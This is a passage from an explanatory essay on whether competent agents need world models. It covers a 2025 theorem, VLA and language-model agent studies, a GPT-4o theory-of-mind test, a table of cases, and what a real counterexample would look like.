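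*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares policies that only predict actions with policies that also learn to predict the world. World modelling clearly improved performance, especially on long tasks and in changing scenes. This suggests that the action-only policies lacked an accurate model they could use, although the extra training might have helped for some other reason. The larger gains on long tasks also fit the 2025 theorem, in which longer goals require a more accurate model. But the comparison can't show that world modelling is necessary, since the action-only policies often succeed too.

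Language-model agents do a much wider range of work. The environments *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulates for them also include web search and software engineering. Zhu explains how such agents could learn a world model without anyone designing one. Their training text describes many actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach them what actions do.

Language-model agents can now complete long and varied jobs, but they don't meet the theorem's worst-case standard because they still fail at some tasks that a better policy could complete. Their environments don't fit the theorem's premises either. A terminal shows only part of a computer's state, websites change, and an agent can't unsend an email.

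Someone could still try to recover a model from a language model's answers, as Richens and colleagues did with their small agents. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-4o, an older language model. The researchers described a character called Jason and varied what he believed, what he wanted, and how things really were. For each of the 243 combinations, they asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open, and they treated the probabilities it gave to the possible answers as its model of Jason's behaviour. They concluded that GPT-4o lacks core features of *theory of mind*, the ability to understand other people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

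This test recovers a model from predictions about someone else, while the 2025 theorem recovers one from an agent's choices as it pursues its own goals. The two recovered models could differ, since a language model might predict that a command works 30% of the time and then plan as if it always worked. A test closer to the theorem would give the agent a simulated computer on which some commands fail at known rates, ask it to choose between plans that depend on those commands, and compare the failure rates implied by its choices with the true rates.

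### Sorting the cases

| System | Premise it fails | What researchers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's robots and light-seeking vehicles | Many goals | No apparent model | Premises not met |
| Taxi network trained on shortest routes | Competence at deeper goals | An impossible street map | Premises not met |
| Orbit predictor | Actions and goals | Accurate predictions but no single law of force | Premises not met |
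| Sokoban player | Many goals, reversible mistakes | Plans and part of a transition function, both in use | Model found |
| Chess network | Many goals, reversible mistakes | Look-ahead that affects its moves | Model found, in part |
| Taxi network trained on random walks | Competence at deeper goals | An accurate map in use | Model found |
| Othello networks | Competence at deeper goals | A decodable board, but a dispute over how they use it | Undecided |
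| Robot policies | Competence at every goal | Decodable information about changes | Undecided |
| Language-model agents | Competence at every goal, reversible mistakes | Too few direct tests | Undecided |

Letcher and colleagues also recovered an accurate world model from the Q-values of the simulated arm they studied.

None of the systems in the table meets all the premises of the 2025 theorem, so none of them can refute it. The models in the Sokoban player and the taxi network don't confirm it either, because the theorem didn't require those systems to have models. They are evidence for a different claim, that training often produces a model because a model is useful. That could be true of most agents even if some competent agents had no model.

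### What would a real counterexample look like?

No agent can be a counterexample to a correct proof. If an agent met every premise of the 2025 theorem and its choices implied a transition function outside the error bound, there would have to be a mistake in the proof. An experiment could, however, refute the broader claim that agents need a model to be good at a wide range of ordinary tasks. It would need four things:

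1. The researchers know the environment's true transition function, and the agent can recover from its mistakes.
2. The agent accepts many goals, including long ones unlike those in its training, and carries on after forced detours.
3. It does nearly as well on these goals as a planner that has the true transition function.
4. Neither its choices nor its internal activity yields an accurate model, although the same methods do recover one from the planner.

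The third and fourth conditions are hard to satisfy together. The more often a wrong model would hurt performance on the tasks, the more the agent's correct choices reveal about the true model, as with the delivery robot's choice of detours.

A counterexample would therefore need varied tasks that an agent can do well without accurate transition probabilities. Suppose a household robot cooked, cleaned and made repairs in thousands of unfamiliar homes, and found another way whenever someone blocked its path. Suppose also that its choices implied that doors, drawers and taps all work half the time, when their true rates ranged from 20% to 95%. If the robot still did nearly as well as the planner, this would show that a broad range of ordinary work can require very little knowledge of the transition function.

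A different counterexample would refute the claim that competent agents *plan* with a model. It would be an agent whose choices imply the right probabilities but which has no part that works like the planner's stored 0.3. The imaginary lookup table is such an agent. To establish that a real agent is one too, researchers would have to show that their methods hadn't missed its model, as the detour tests missed the map in the taxi network.
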